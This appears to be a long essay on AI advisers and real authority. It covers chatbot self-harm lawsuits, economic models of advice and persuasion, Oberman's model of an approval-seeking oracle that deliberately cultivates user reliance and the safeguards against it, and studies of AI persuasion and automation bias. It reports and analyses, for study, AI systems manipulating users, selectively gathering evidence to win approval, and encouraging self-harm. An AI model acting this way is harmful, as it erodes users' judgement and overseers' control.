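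*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a suit by Kentucky's attorney general against Character.AI over conversations from 2025 in which its chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. The company has since added safety measures, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour. On 12 October 2026, Character.AI announced that it had entered bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer through a court-supervised sale (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

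OpenAI faces similar suits over ChatGPT, which it offers as a general assistant. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had given their son detailed information about suicide and encouraged him. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denies ChatGPT caused his death. OpenAI says that he broke its terms of use, that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, and that he had sought help from people around him, who ignored him. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, filed a suit with comparable claims.

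Another case involves harm to someone who wasn't using the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and lawsuits allege that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let a suit by Soelberg's estate proceed alongside a state suit on behalf of his mother's estate. The judge did not rule on whether ChatGPT was to blame.

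These cases are weaker evidence than an experiment. The claims come from one side of a lawsuit, and a settlement leaves the cause undecided. Duffy cites a Pew survey in which nearly a third of US teenagers said they used chatbots daily, so some teenagers who die by suicide will have been using one even if chatbots never contribute. Records of what a chatbot told a person shortly before a death are better evidence than the timing alone, but they can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

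The cases show where the advisory argument relies on a healthy adult reader. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case cites a term telling users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. The second condition assumes much the same ability to doubt the system, which a lonely 14-year-old or a man with delusions may lack, especially if the chatbot tends to tell users what they want to hear. A system's role can also change without its developer deciding to change it. Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), Habib's family say he had used it only occasionally for almost three years, for homework and hobbies, before his conversations turned to philosophy and death.

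The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued rules for this kind of conversation in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to Just Security, they cover services that imitate a person's personality and communication style and sustain an emotional interaction, but exempt ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools. The law firm Latham & Watkins says providers must carry out a safety assessment and report to provincial regulators before launching a service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. Providers must also give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

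The Chinese regulators have decided that a chatbot can need supervision even if it only talks. The user thresholds make sense because a fault in a popular service reaches many people at once, which is also why small effects matter in a feed. The exemption is harder to apply because a general assistant may answer homework questions for one teenager and be the closest confidant of another. A regulator who classifies the assistant by its advertised purpose could miss the second use.

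### Which of these harms could be catastrophic?

The deaths in the chatbot cases are terrible, but they fall far short of the ten million required by Sotala and Yampolskiy's definition of a catastrophe. They also happen separately, over months or years, which gives families, journalists, courts and regulators time to react. Character.AI restricted its service for minors while the lawsuits against it were pending. A society may react too late for many people, or not at all, but harms of this kind usually leave it able to respond.

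Political hostility caused by a feed is not a catastrophe either, though it could contribute to one, for example by helping a reckless leader win a close election in a country with nuclear weapons. But many other people and institutions would have to fail before the harm became catastrophic, and a 2-point change on a scale of feelings is not enough to estimate how likely that is.

An agent trained in games could cause catastrophic harm more directly, but only if it became much more capable and someone gave it control of something dangerous. If an engineer connected a successor to SIMA 2 to a power grid's controls, it would no longer be confined to games.

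## How can an adviser without authority settle a decision?

An adviser can settle a decision if it knows much more than the person who has the right to make it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate it. Those executives, in turn, often rubber-stamp projects that their divisions propose.

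In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate choose one of several projects or none. The projects all look alike until somebody investigates. The superior has probability E of learning how good each project is, and the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder. If the superior knows, she picks her favourite, whatever he recommends. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. This is rational because his favourite is usually worth something to her, while picking at random would risk a project that does her serious damage. If neither knows, they choose no project.

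The superior's expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her effort

where B is the value to her of her favourite project and α is the fraction of that value she gets, on average, from his. More checking is worth her while until its marginal cost reaches (1 − αe)B. That amount shrinks as e or α rises, so a better adviser gives its superior less reason to check.

An example with invented figures shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the marginal cost of checking is E·B, so she chooses E = 1 − αe. Suppose his favourite option is the same as hers four times in five and is otherwise worthless to her, so α is 0.8.

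| Adviser's chance of knowing | Superior's chance of knowing | Decisions the adviser settles | Decisions in which she approves a worthless project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 4% |
| 95% | 24% | 72% | 14% |

The superior's payoff rises from 0.58B to 0.79B with the second adviser. But she now controls about a quarter of the decisions instead of 60 per cent, even though her job and rights have not changed.

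The superior's choice of E depends on how good the adviser's recommendations are for her, not on why some of them are bad. An honest model that underestimates maintenance costs lowers α just as a self-interested official does. But she can act only on her estimate of α, so if she hasn't noticed the model's fault, she will check too little.

Overload also transfers real authority to an adviser, because a minister with two hundred bids to consider in an afternoon can't learn much about any of them. Aghion and Tirole found that urgency makes a superior more likely to approve a proposal after a cursory look. Sharing the responsibility among several superiors may not help, because they can check less than one would if each leaves the work to the others. Aghion and Tirole also suggested that a subordinate might delay submitting a proposal his superior would dislike, to leave her less time to review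 it, although the delay could make her suspicious.

A subordinate can also withhold information that would make his advice easier to check. In the model, he gains from helping his superior investigate only if β, the fraction of his best payoff that he gets when she chooses, is greater than e, which measures how well informed he is. The better informed he is, the less he gains by helping. By the same reasoning, an AI system whose aims differed from its users' would have less reason to make its advice easy to check as it became more capable.

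Even a superior who knows nothing gets some value from the right to refuse. If one project would harm her and the subordinate can prove which one it is, she can refuse to sign anything until he has ruled that project out. This works only with evidence she can verify. If the ministry's model writes that no bid involves a protected building, the minister has to take that on trust, but she can check a copy of each building's entry in the planning register.

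Aghion and Tirole's argument for leaving subordinates alone may not apply to machines. Close supervision discourages people from investigating, because a superior may overrule what they find. It is unlikely to make a language model examine a budget less thoroughly, so a ministry could probably check the model's work more often without making the work worse.

Outsiders can't easily tell who holds real authority. Counting how often the superior overrules the adviser can mislead because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, a subordinate who expects a refusal won't make the proposal. A minister who signs every list from a model may have stopped reading the lists, or her views may be so firm that the lists have come to match her views.

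### Persuading a judge without lying

A superior who approves advice because she is too busy to check it could regain control by studying the evidence, but that may not be enough if the adviser chose what evidence to gather. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly.

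If he doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation reveals the truth every time, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. He gets the most convictions from a test that is imprecise in one direction. It never clears a guilty defendant, and it flags 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the test flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees a flag, she calculates the probability of guilt as

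0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

and convicts. (At exactly 50 per cent she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. If the test flagged slightly fewer innocent people, she would positively want to convict.) The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty. She also knows that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions, and he has told her nothing false.

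The investigation makes the judge neither more nor less accurate. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she is right about all 40 people she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70. A rational listener who knows how an adviser selected the evidence can't do worse on average by hearing it, because she can always ignore it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would serve the prosecutor better. Even if the rules let him lie or conceal results, a judge who reasoned correctly would convict at most 60 per cent of defendants on average. More generally, if a listener who reasons correctly starts with belief p and needs a higher belief t to act, any adviser, however intelligent, can get her to act in at most a fraction p/t of cases. A demanding standard of proof therefore protects people even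 when the other side controls the evidence. A judge who insisted on 90 per cent certainty would convict at most 33 defendants in 100, of whom about 3 would be innocent.

Robertson studied a judge who minds convicting the innocent more than acquitting the guilty. Even if she minds it far more, the prosecutor still benefits from persuasion, but only if he doesn't underestimate how much she minds. With the judge who needs 90 per cent certainty, the original test would produce no convictions, because a flag raises her belief in guilt only to 50 per cent. *Bayesian Persuasion* also assumes that both sides know how common guilt is. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor too inexperienced to know this, facing a judge who does. An AI system that advised hundreds of ministries would be less likely than a new prosecutor to lack such knowledge.

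The ministry's model could be in the prosecutor's position if its developers had trained it to get recommendations approved. Suppose 30 of every 100 bids deserve funding, and the minister approves any bid that seems at least 50% likely to deserve it. The model could report the result of a cost check that every good bid and 3/7 of the bad ones pass. Every figure in its report would be correct, so an auditor who verified each one would find nothing wrong. The auditor would have to ask which other checks the model could have run.

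The 60 per cent ceiling protects the judge only because she knows the proportion of guilty defendants, knows exactly how the test works, and calculates without mistakes. A minister advised by a language model rarely knows why it mentioned one fact and left out another. If the judge wrongly believed that the test was accurate, she would convict everyone it flagged, and the prosecutor could then use a test that flagged everyone. Her calculation is also easy because a defendant is either guilty or innocent. A discussion of persuasive AI on the web forum LessWrong, also titled *Bayesian Persuasion*, includes the objection that in most real cases it would be practically impossible to define all the possible states of the world.

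### How much a biased adviser can convey

The prosecutor benefits from the law that makes him report honestly, because without it the judge would have less reason to believe a flag. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers cases where a report is only partly credible. In one example, a central bank sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes whatever message the country's leader wants, and a firm must decide how much to invest without knowing which one it has read.

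Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed an adviser who knows the truth and can say anything without penalty, and a listener who knows how his interests differ from hers. They showed that he will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

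Economists often illustrate the result with a simple version called the uniform-quadratic case. Suppose a surveyor advises a minister on grants for roof repairs. The right grant is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 thousand, and the surveyor knows what it is. The minister wants to pay exactly the right amount, but the surveyor wants her to pay 5 thousand more. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the grant paid and the amount they want.

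If the minister believed precise figures, the surveyor would add 5 thousand to each one. She would learn to subtract 5, he would start adding 10, and precise figures would soon mean nothing. He can still be believable if he is vague. Suppose he says only whether a repair is small, medium or large, and the minister pays the midpoint of the range she thinks he means. When the right amount is on the border between two ranges, he must have no preference between the two grants, or he would shift the border. This requires each range to be wider than the one below it by 4b, where b is his bias as a fraction of the whole scale. If there are N ranges and the narrowest has width w, they fill the scale when

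N·w + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The width w has to be greater than zero, so 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1. The largest N that satisfies this is the largest number of distinguishable messages.

| Bias as a share of the scale | Most messages the adviser can convey |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

An adviser with only one possible message says the same thing whatever the truth is, so the minister learns nothing. The surveyor's bias of 0.05 allows three ranges: 0 to about 13 thousand, 13 to 47 thousand, and 47 to 100 thousand. The ranges get wider towards the top because he wants larger grants. Calling a repair small goes against his own interest, so the minister can read that message more precisely.

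His advice still helps her. Without it she would pay 50 thousand every time, and her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would be about 29 thousand. The three messages reduce it to about 13 thousand. Crawford and Sobel also found that, under some further assumptions, the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike, if they use the most informative set of messages available to them.

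A credulous minister who paid whatever figure the surveyor named would do even better in this example, with a typical error of about 5 thousand. A suspicious minister forces the surveyor to be vague, and his vagueness leads to larger errors than his bias would. But if he wanted 50 thousand more than the right amount, the credulous minister's typical error would be about 41 thousand, and she would do better to ignore him. Trusting an adviser can therefore be sensible if its bias is small, but the person taking the advice has to know how large the bias is. People who use a language model may not know how large its bias is, or even in which direction it runs.

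### When advice changes how much people rely on it

These listeners all reason well from what they know, and none of them gets used to agreeing with an adviser. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a theoretical paper from August 2026, Adam Oberman of McGill University assumes a listener who does. He points out that safety has to last for a whole relationship, and being free to ignore advice in a single exchange doesn't guarantee that. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions, which are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later she can't work out the route on her own. Her goals haven't changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

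Oberman represents reliance by a number ε between 0 and 1, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round the oracle sends a message m and the world moves from its present state to a new one. The probabilities of the possible new states are

(1 − ε) × T₀ + ε × D(m)

where T₀ gives the probabilities if the person does what she would have done anyway, and D(m) gives them if she does what the message directs. If ε is 0 the oracle has no influence, and if ε is 1 it is in effect an agent that acts through her. Reliance then changes according to

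new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is the rate at which the message builds it. The factor (1 − ε) slows growth as reliance approaches its maximum. For example, if ε is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, the new ε is 0.19 + 0.08, or 0.27. If every message had the same η, reliance would settle at η/(η + δ), which is two thirds with these figures.

A message's effect on a person's reliance on the adviser is separate from the action it recommends. For example, a flattering message can increase her reliance while recommending what she already planned to do. An inspector who looked only for messages that changed her behaviour would miss this message.

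#### Answering or cultivating

In the model, the oracle aims to maximise the user's total approval over all rounds. In each round it can either answer, giving the most helpful reply and building no reliance, or cultivate, sending a slightly less useful message that increases the user's reliance. Cultivating immediately lowers approval by c. It raises approval later because people who already defer to an adviser question its answers less and rate them more highly. This adds αε to approval in every round, where α is the weight of reliance in approval.

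Future approval counts for less than present approval. The discount factor, γ, is the weight of one round's approval relative to the round before. A value of 0.95 means that the next round counts 95 per cent as much as this one, which makes the oracle look roughly 20 rounds ahead. If reliance doesn't fade, a single cultivating message raises ε by η(1 − ε) for good. It is worth sending when the extra approval in all later rounds exceeds its cost:

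αη(1 − ε) × γ/(1 − γ) > c

For a user who starts with no reliance, ε is 0, and the condition holds when γ is above a patience threshold of

γ* = c/(αη + c)

Below the threshold, the best policy is always to answer. Above it, the best policy is to cultivate at first and then stop. As ε rises, each cultivating message adds less reliance, and it stops being worth its cost when ε reaches

1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ)

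Oberman's main example sets α at 1, c at 0.1 and η at 0.01. The threshold is then 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. With γ at 0.95, the first cultivating message earns 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19 in later approval at a cost of 0.1. The oracle keeps cultivating until reliance reaches about 0.47, which takes 64 rounds, and gives only its best answers from then on. The same formulas give these results for other discount factors:

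| Discount factor | Rounds of cultivation | Reliance when cultivation stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 64 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 459 | 0.99 |

The oracle has the same abilities and reward in every row, and only the weight on the future changes. A safety test of short conversations could therefore show that a system answers straightforwardly, but miss how a system with the same reward would behave over a relationship of several hundred rounds.

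If the relationship ends after a fixed number of rounds and reliance returns to zero, cultivation has less time to benefit the oracle. In a session of 15 rounds, a cultivating message in the first round affects 14 later ones and gains the oracle about 0.097, slightly less than the 0.1 it gives up by sending the message. In a session of 16 rounds, the message affects 15 later ones and gains about 0.102, so the oracle now has an incentive to cultivate. Harm increases only slightly at that point, because the best policy cultivates only in the first round and reliance rises to just 0.01.

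#### What the person loses

Oberman measures a person's power by what she could still be sure of achieving if the oracle sent the worst possible messages. In his example, she repeatedly chooses between a difficult, worthwhile task and an easy, worthless one. On her own she would always choose the worthwhile task, but when her reliance on the oracle is 0.47, she can be sure of doing it in only 53 per cent of rounds.

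She may do better than that. She would lose nothing by following an oracle that always recommended the worthwhile task, and this counts in the oracle's favour in Oberman's overall index of loss. But her guarantee would still be 53 per cent, because she couldn't resist if the recommendations changed. The finance minister has the same problem if she signs the model's list every year. She loses nothing while the lists are good, but she depends entirely on their staying good.

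For this measure, Oberman assumes that the oracle can recommend anything the user could do on her own, including carrying on as before. Otherwise, more reliance could reduce the oracle's power. For example, an oracle that could only recommend B would be worse off with an obedient user if its reward depended on her doing A. The assumption is reasonable for current advisers because a language model can recommend almost anything.

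### What a launch check, a cap and a reset each limit

Oberman applied the model to three ways of making an oracle safe. In the first, operators measure the user's reliance once, at launch, and require that no single message can shift her behaviour by more than her current level of reliance. Every message passes this test automatically. If she follows the advice 10 per cent of the time, a message can't change more than 10 per cent of what she does, and if her reliance later rises to 47 per cent, the limit rises with it. Oberman proves that no bound that is calculated only from reliance at launch and ignores how far ahead the oracle's goal extends can rule out an almost total loss later.

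This result is less damaging to safety testing in general than it may sound, because the check Oberman analyses is very weak. A company could instead measure reliance every month and withdraw the system if it rose too far. Oberman's paper excludes protocols that adapt during use, such as this one.

A cap on influence keeps reliance below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversations. A ministry could impose one by having the model advise on one bid in twenty, chosen at random, while officials decided the rest without its help. The cap limits how much of her future control the person can lose. If the best she could achieve in a round is worth 1, her worst-case loss over all future rounds is at most

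ε̄/(1 − γ)²

where ε̄ is the cap and γ is now the weight she gives to the future. With γ at 0.95, everything she could ever achieve is worth 20. A cap of 1 per cent limits her loss to 4, a fifth of the total. A cap of 5 per cent gives a limit of 20, which is no protection, although the true loss may be far smaller. A cap also leaves the incentive in place, since cultivation still pays until reliance reaches the cap, unless the cap is too low to leave room for it.

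A memory reset returns reliance to a starting level after a set number of rounds. If that level is zero and the sessions are short enough, as with 15 rounds in the example, the reset removes the system's reason to cultivate reliance. But it doesn't limit how much influence a system could gain within a session. If each message could close 20 per cent of the remaining gap to full reliance, reliance could reach 96 per cent by the last of 15 rounds.

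A reset may also be hard to carry out. A company can erase what a chatbot has stored about a user, but that would not by itself make the user less reliant on it, because the user will remember that its advice was good last week. A break between sessions might weaken the habit. Oberman lets reliance restart above zero when he calculates how much influence a session can produce, but he assumes it restarts at zero when he shows that a reset removes the incentive.

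None of the three safeguards undoes steering that has already happened. Suppose a ministry owns an irreplaceable stock of emergency grain, and every month an adviser recommends selling all of it. A cap holds reliance at 5 per cent, so each month there is a 5 per cent chance that the ministry follows the advice. The chance that it still has the grain after 50 months is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. The adviser has little influence in any one month, but it only has to succeed once, because resetting reliance to zero after the sale would not bring the grain back. For decisions like this, a limit on what the ministry may sell would protect the grain better than a limit on how often the ministry takes advice.

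A cap blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset erases memory that may make the system more useful. Neither stops people from losing skills they no longer practise, so the driver could delete her assistant and still not know the way. Oberman also notes that the people who enforce a cap may use AI themselves. If they rely on the same kind of advice, they may be willing to raise the cap.

### How far Oberman's model applies

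In each round of this model, the person either follows the message or does what she would have done without it. A real driver might hear an unexpected instruction to turn left, guess that there is traffic ahead, and choose a third route. Oberman shows that a person who can use messages in this way keeps at least as much power as his formulas give her, so the formulas may overstate her loss. When she relies on the adviser completely, this ability makes no difference, because she no longer acts on her own judgement.

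He also makes reliance depend only on how cultivating the messages are, not on how good the advice is, so the minister in this model wouldn't become more cautious after the roofs began to leak. This suits a worst-case analysis, but it leaves out how people usually discover that an adviser is bad. The omission matters less when the damage takes years to appear or when the person never learns what would have happened otherwise, both of which are common in government.

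Most of the exact results assume that reliance doesn't fade during a relationship. When Oberman allowed it to fade, he could calculate the best policy only numerically, and he did so for four sets of figures. In each, cultivating reliance was worthwhile over a narrower range of reliance levels than the simple formula suggests. The model also leaves out changes in what the person wants, which he describes as future work. An adviser that changed a minister's goals would not need to change how often she followed its advice.

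The numbers in the example are illustrative; Oberman does not estimate them from data on how people use AI. Small changes to them have large effects. If η were 0.02 instead of 0.01, cultivation would be worthwhile in sessions as short as 7 rounds. If c were 0.2 instead of 0.1, cultivation would never be worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.95, however long the session. The example is therefore not evidence that a 15-round limit makes a chatbot safe.

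Oberman is affiliated with LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is working on AI systems that answer questions without pursuing goals, and the paper fits that programme because it traces the danger to rewarding an oracle for approval. The affiliation matters more for his choice of assumptions than for his proofs, which other researchers can check.

He concludes that "the dangerous capability is not intelligence; it is persistence." His own example supports a narrower claim, that persistence is dangerous in this model only when the system also has something to gain from being relied on. If α is zero, so that a user's reliance adds nothing to her approval, cultivation is never worthwhile for the system, however long the relationship lasts. Developers could remove that gain if they found a way to train an adviser without rewarding it for approval.

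## How far do people follow AI advice?

Oberman's numbers were only illustrative, but researchers have begun to measure how real people respond to AI. Some studies measure whether talking to an AI changes a person's opinions, and others whether people accept its advice when it is wrong. A few look at whether reliance grows with use, as it does in Oberman's model. A person can be easy to influence in one way but not another. A voter might, for example, change her mind about a tax after talking to a chatbot but still notice when it miscalculates her own tax bill.

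### Whether AI changes opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive.

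The most effective strategy was to give people a lot of information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving a model personal details about the participant added less than one point. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. They also made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o version, by using a second program to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not prevent people from obtaining persuasive AI.

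Models tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was told to use information and 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims rather than the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people.

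These results do not show whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which was first released as a preprint in June 2026. In every group of human persuaders but the first, the best could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

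| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

Most of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI, but its lead over them disappeared when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits cut the checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

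A ministry could apply the same limit to its adviser, though it would lose useful information along with the persuasive power. The limit would still leave the AI as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater, and a ministry could run thousands of copies at once. The ministry also couldn't count on its staff to notice false claims. In the experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

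In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The average donation was about 21 pence higher after a conversation with the AI than after a control conversation, and about 7 pence higher after a conversation with a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. This result may not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because they don't count small donations to charity as a test of it. But AI has clearly outperformed trained people at changing political opinions in writing.

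These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a September follow-up to the 2026 experiments, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading is reassuring about an election that is months away, but less so about decisions made soon after the advice, such as when a minister reads a recommendation and signs it the same afternoon.

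The participants were also paid, and the political conversations in the 2026 study typically lasted 14 minutes. A busy official might skim a 294-word reply or not read it. Every model had instructions to persuade, which a ministry's AI adviser would not normally have. The experiments therefore measure how much AI can sway an attentive reader when instructed to persuade, rather than how much an ordinary AI adviser does.

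### Whether people accept wrong advice

Many of the best trials on wrong advice involve doctors, because researchers can use cases with known diagnoses and insert errors into the advice. The researchers look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss problems the machine didn't flag.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate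 errors. These doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

Not all of those 14 points are harm from bad advice. The other doctors received good advice on all six cases, so a doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have had less help. Every participant had also taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

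A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning. In it, 72 doctors with AI training could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing each recommendation's likely reliability. That group scored 7.6 points higher. However, the traffic light was itself AI advice, because it combined ratings from three other language models. Other models can probably spot a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves.

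Citations may be a better safeguard, because a doctor can check them without trusting the model, but they do not prevent every mistake. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant called CORA that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They asked 46 doctors to answer 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

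The researchers then looked at the decisions in which the advice could have made a difference, for better or worse:

| | Wrong doctors who switched to CORA's correct answer | Right doctors who gave up their answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All such decisions | 64% | 35% |
| No source seemed to support CORA | 34% | 8% |
| At least one source seemed to support CORA | 77% | 65% |

Overall, the doctors were much more likely to accept good advice than bad. But when a source seemed to support CORA's answer, they accepted bad advice almost as often as good. The 65 per cent is 15 decisions out of 23, so the true figure could be quite different. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign the citations at random, and wrong answers with apparent support may have been more plausible. Even so, most of these doctors gave up a correct answer after looking at the sources and judging them, which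 many readers don't do.

Explaining AI recommendations does not always protect people from bad ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

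#### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of automation bias range from a few per cent to more than half, partly because researchers count different things. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a sample. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the experts accepted more than 7 per cent of its wrong advice. They changed their judgement to agree with the AI only 67 times, and more than half of those changes were from right to wrong.

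Wrong AI suggestions made radiologists much less accurate in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The 27 radiologists saw 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more advanced training strongly protected radiology residents against automation bias, but the study had only 20 participants.

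Counting how often people agree with a wrong AI can overstate its influence, because some of them would have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this in 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors and simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only some. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 56 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion and 39 per cent of the time if they didn't. The difference of 17 points was not statistically significant.

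The AI also improved the doctors' diagnoses. Those who could see its suggestions included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75 per cent of consultations, against 62 per cent for those who couldn't. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the system, but the team published its data and code, and the people who marked the diagnoses did not know which doctors had seen the AI's suggestions.

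### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. When the advice comes from a machine, psychologists call this reluctance "algorithm aversion". In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors did not adopt CORA's answer in 36 per cent of the decisions where they were wrong at first and CORA was right.

An earlier trial suggests that doctors can gain almost nothing from a capable model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors took part, and the median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

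Aversion is only one possible explanation. A doctor with access to a chatbot may not ask it the right question, or may leave out a symptom that the researchers included when they tested the model alone. According to *AI Consilium*, assistance did help doctors in two later trials. Doctors with GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks in a 2025 trial, although they took longer, and AI improved diagnosis in a 2026 trial whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors with AI were not reliably better than the AI alone in either trial.

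This is a problem for the advisory proposal, because leaving the decision to a person can reduce accuracy. A hospital that cared only about its average results might let the model decide. The argument for keeping the doctor then has to be that she would catch errors, including rare and serious ones that a test with six written cases is unlikely to measure.

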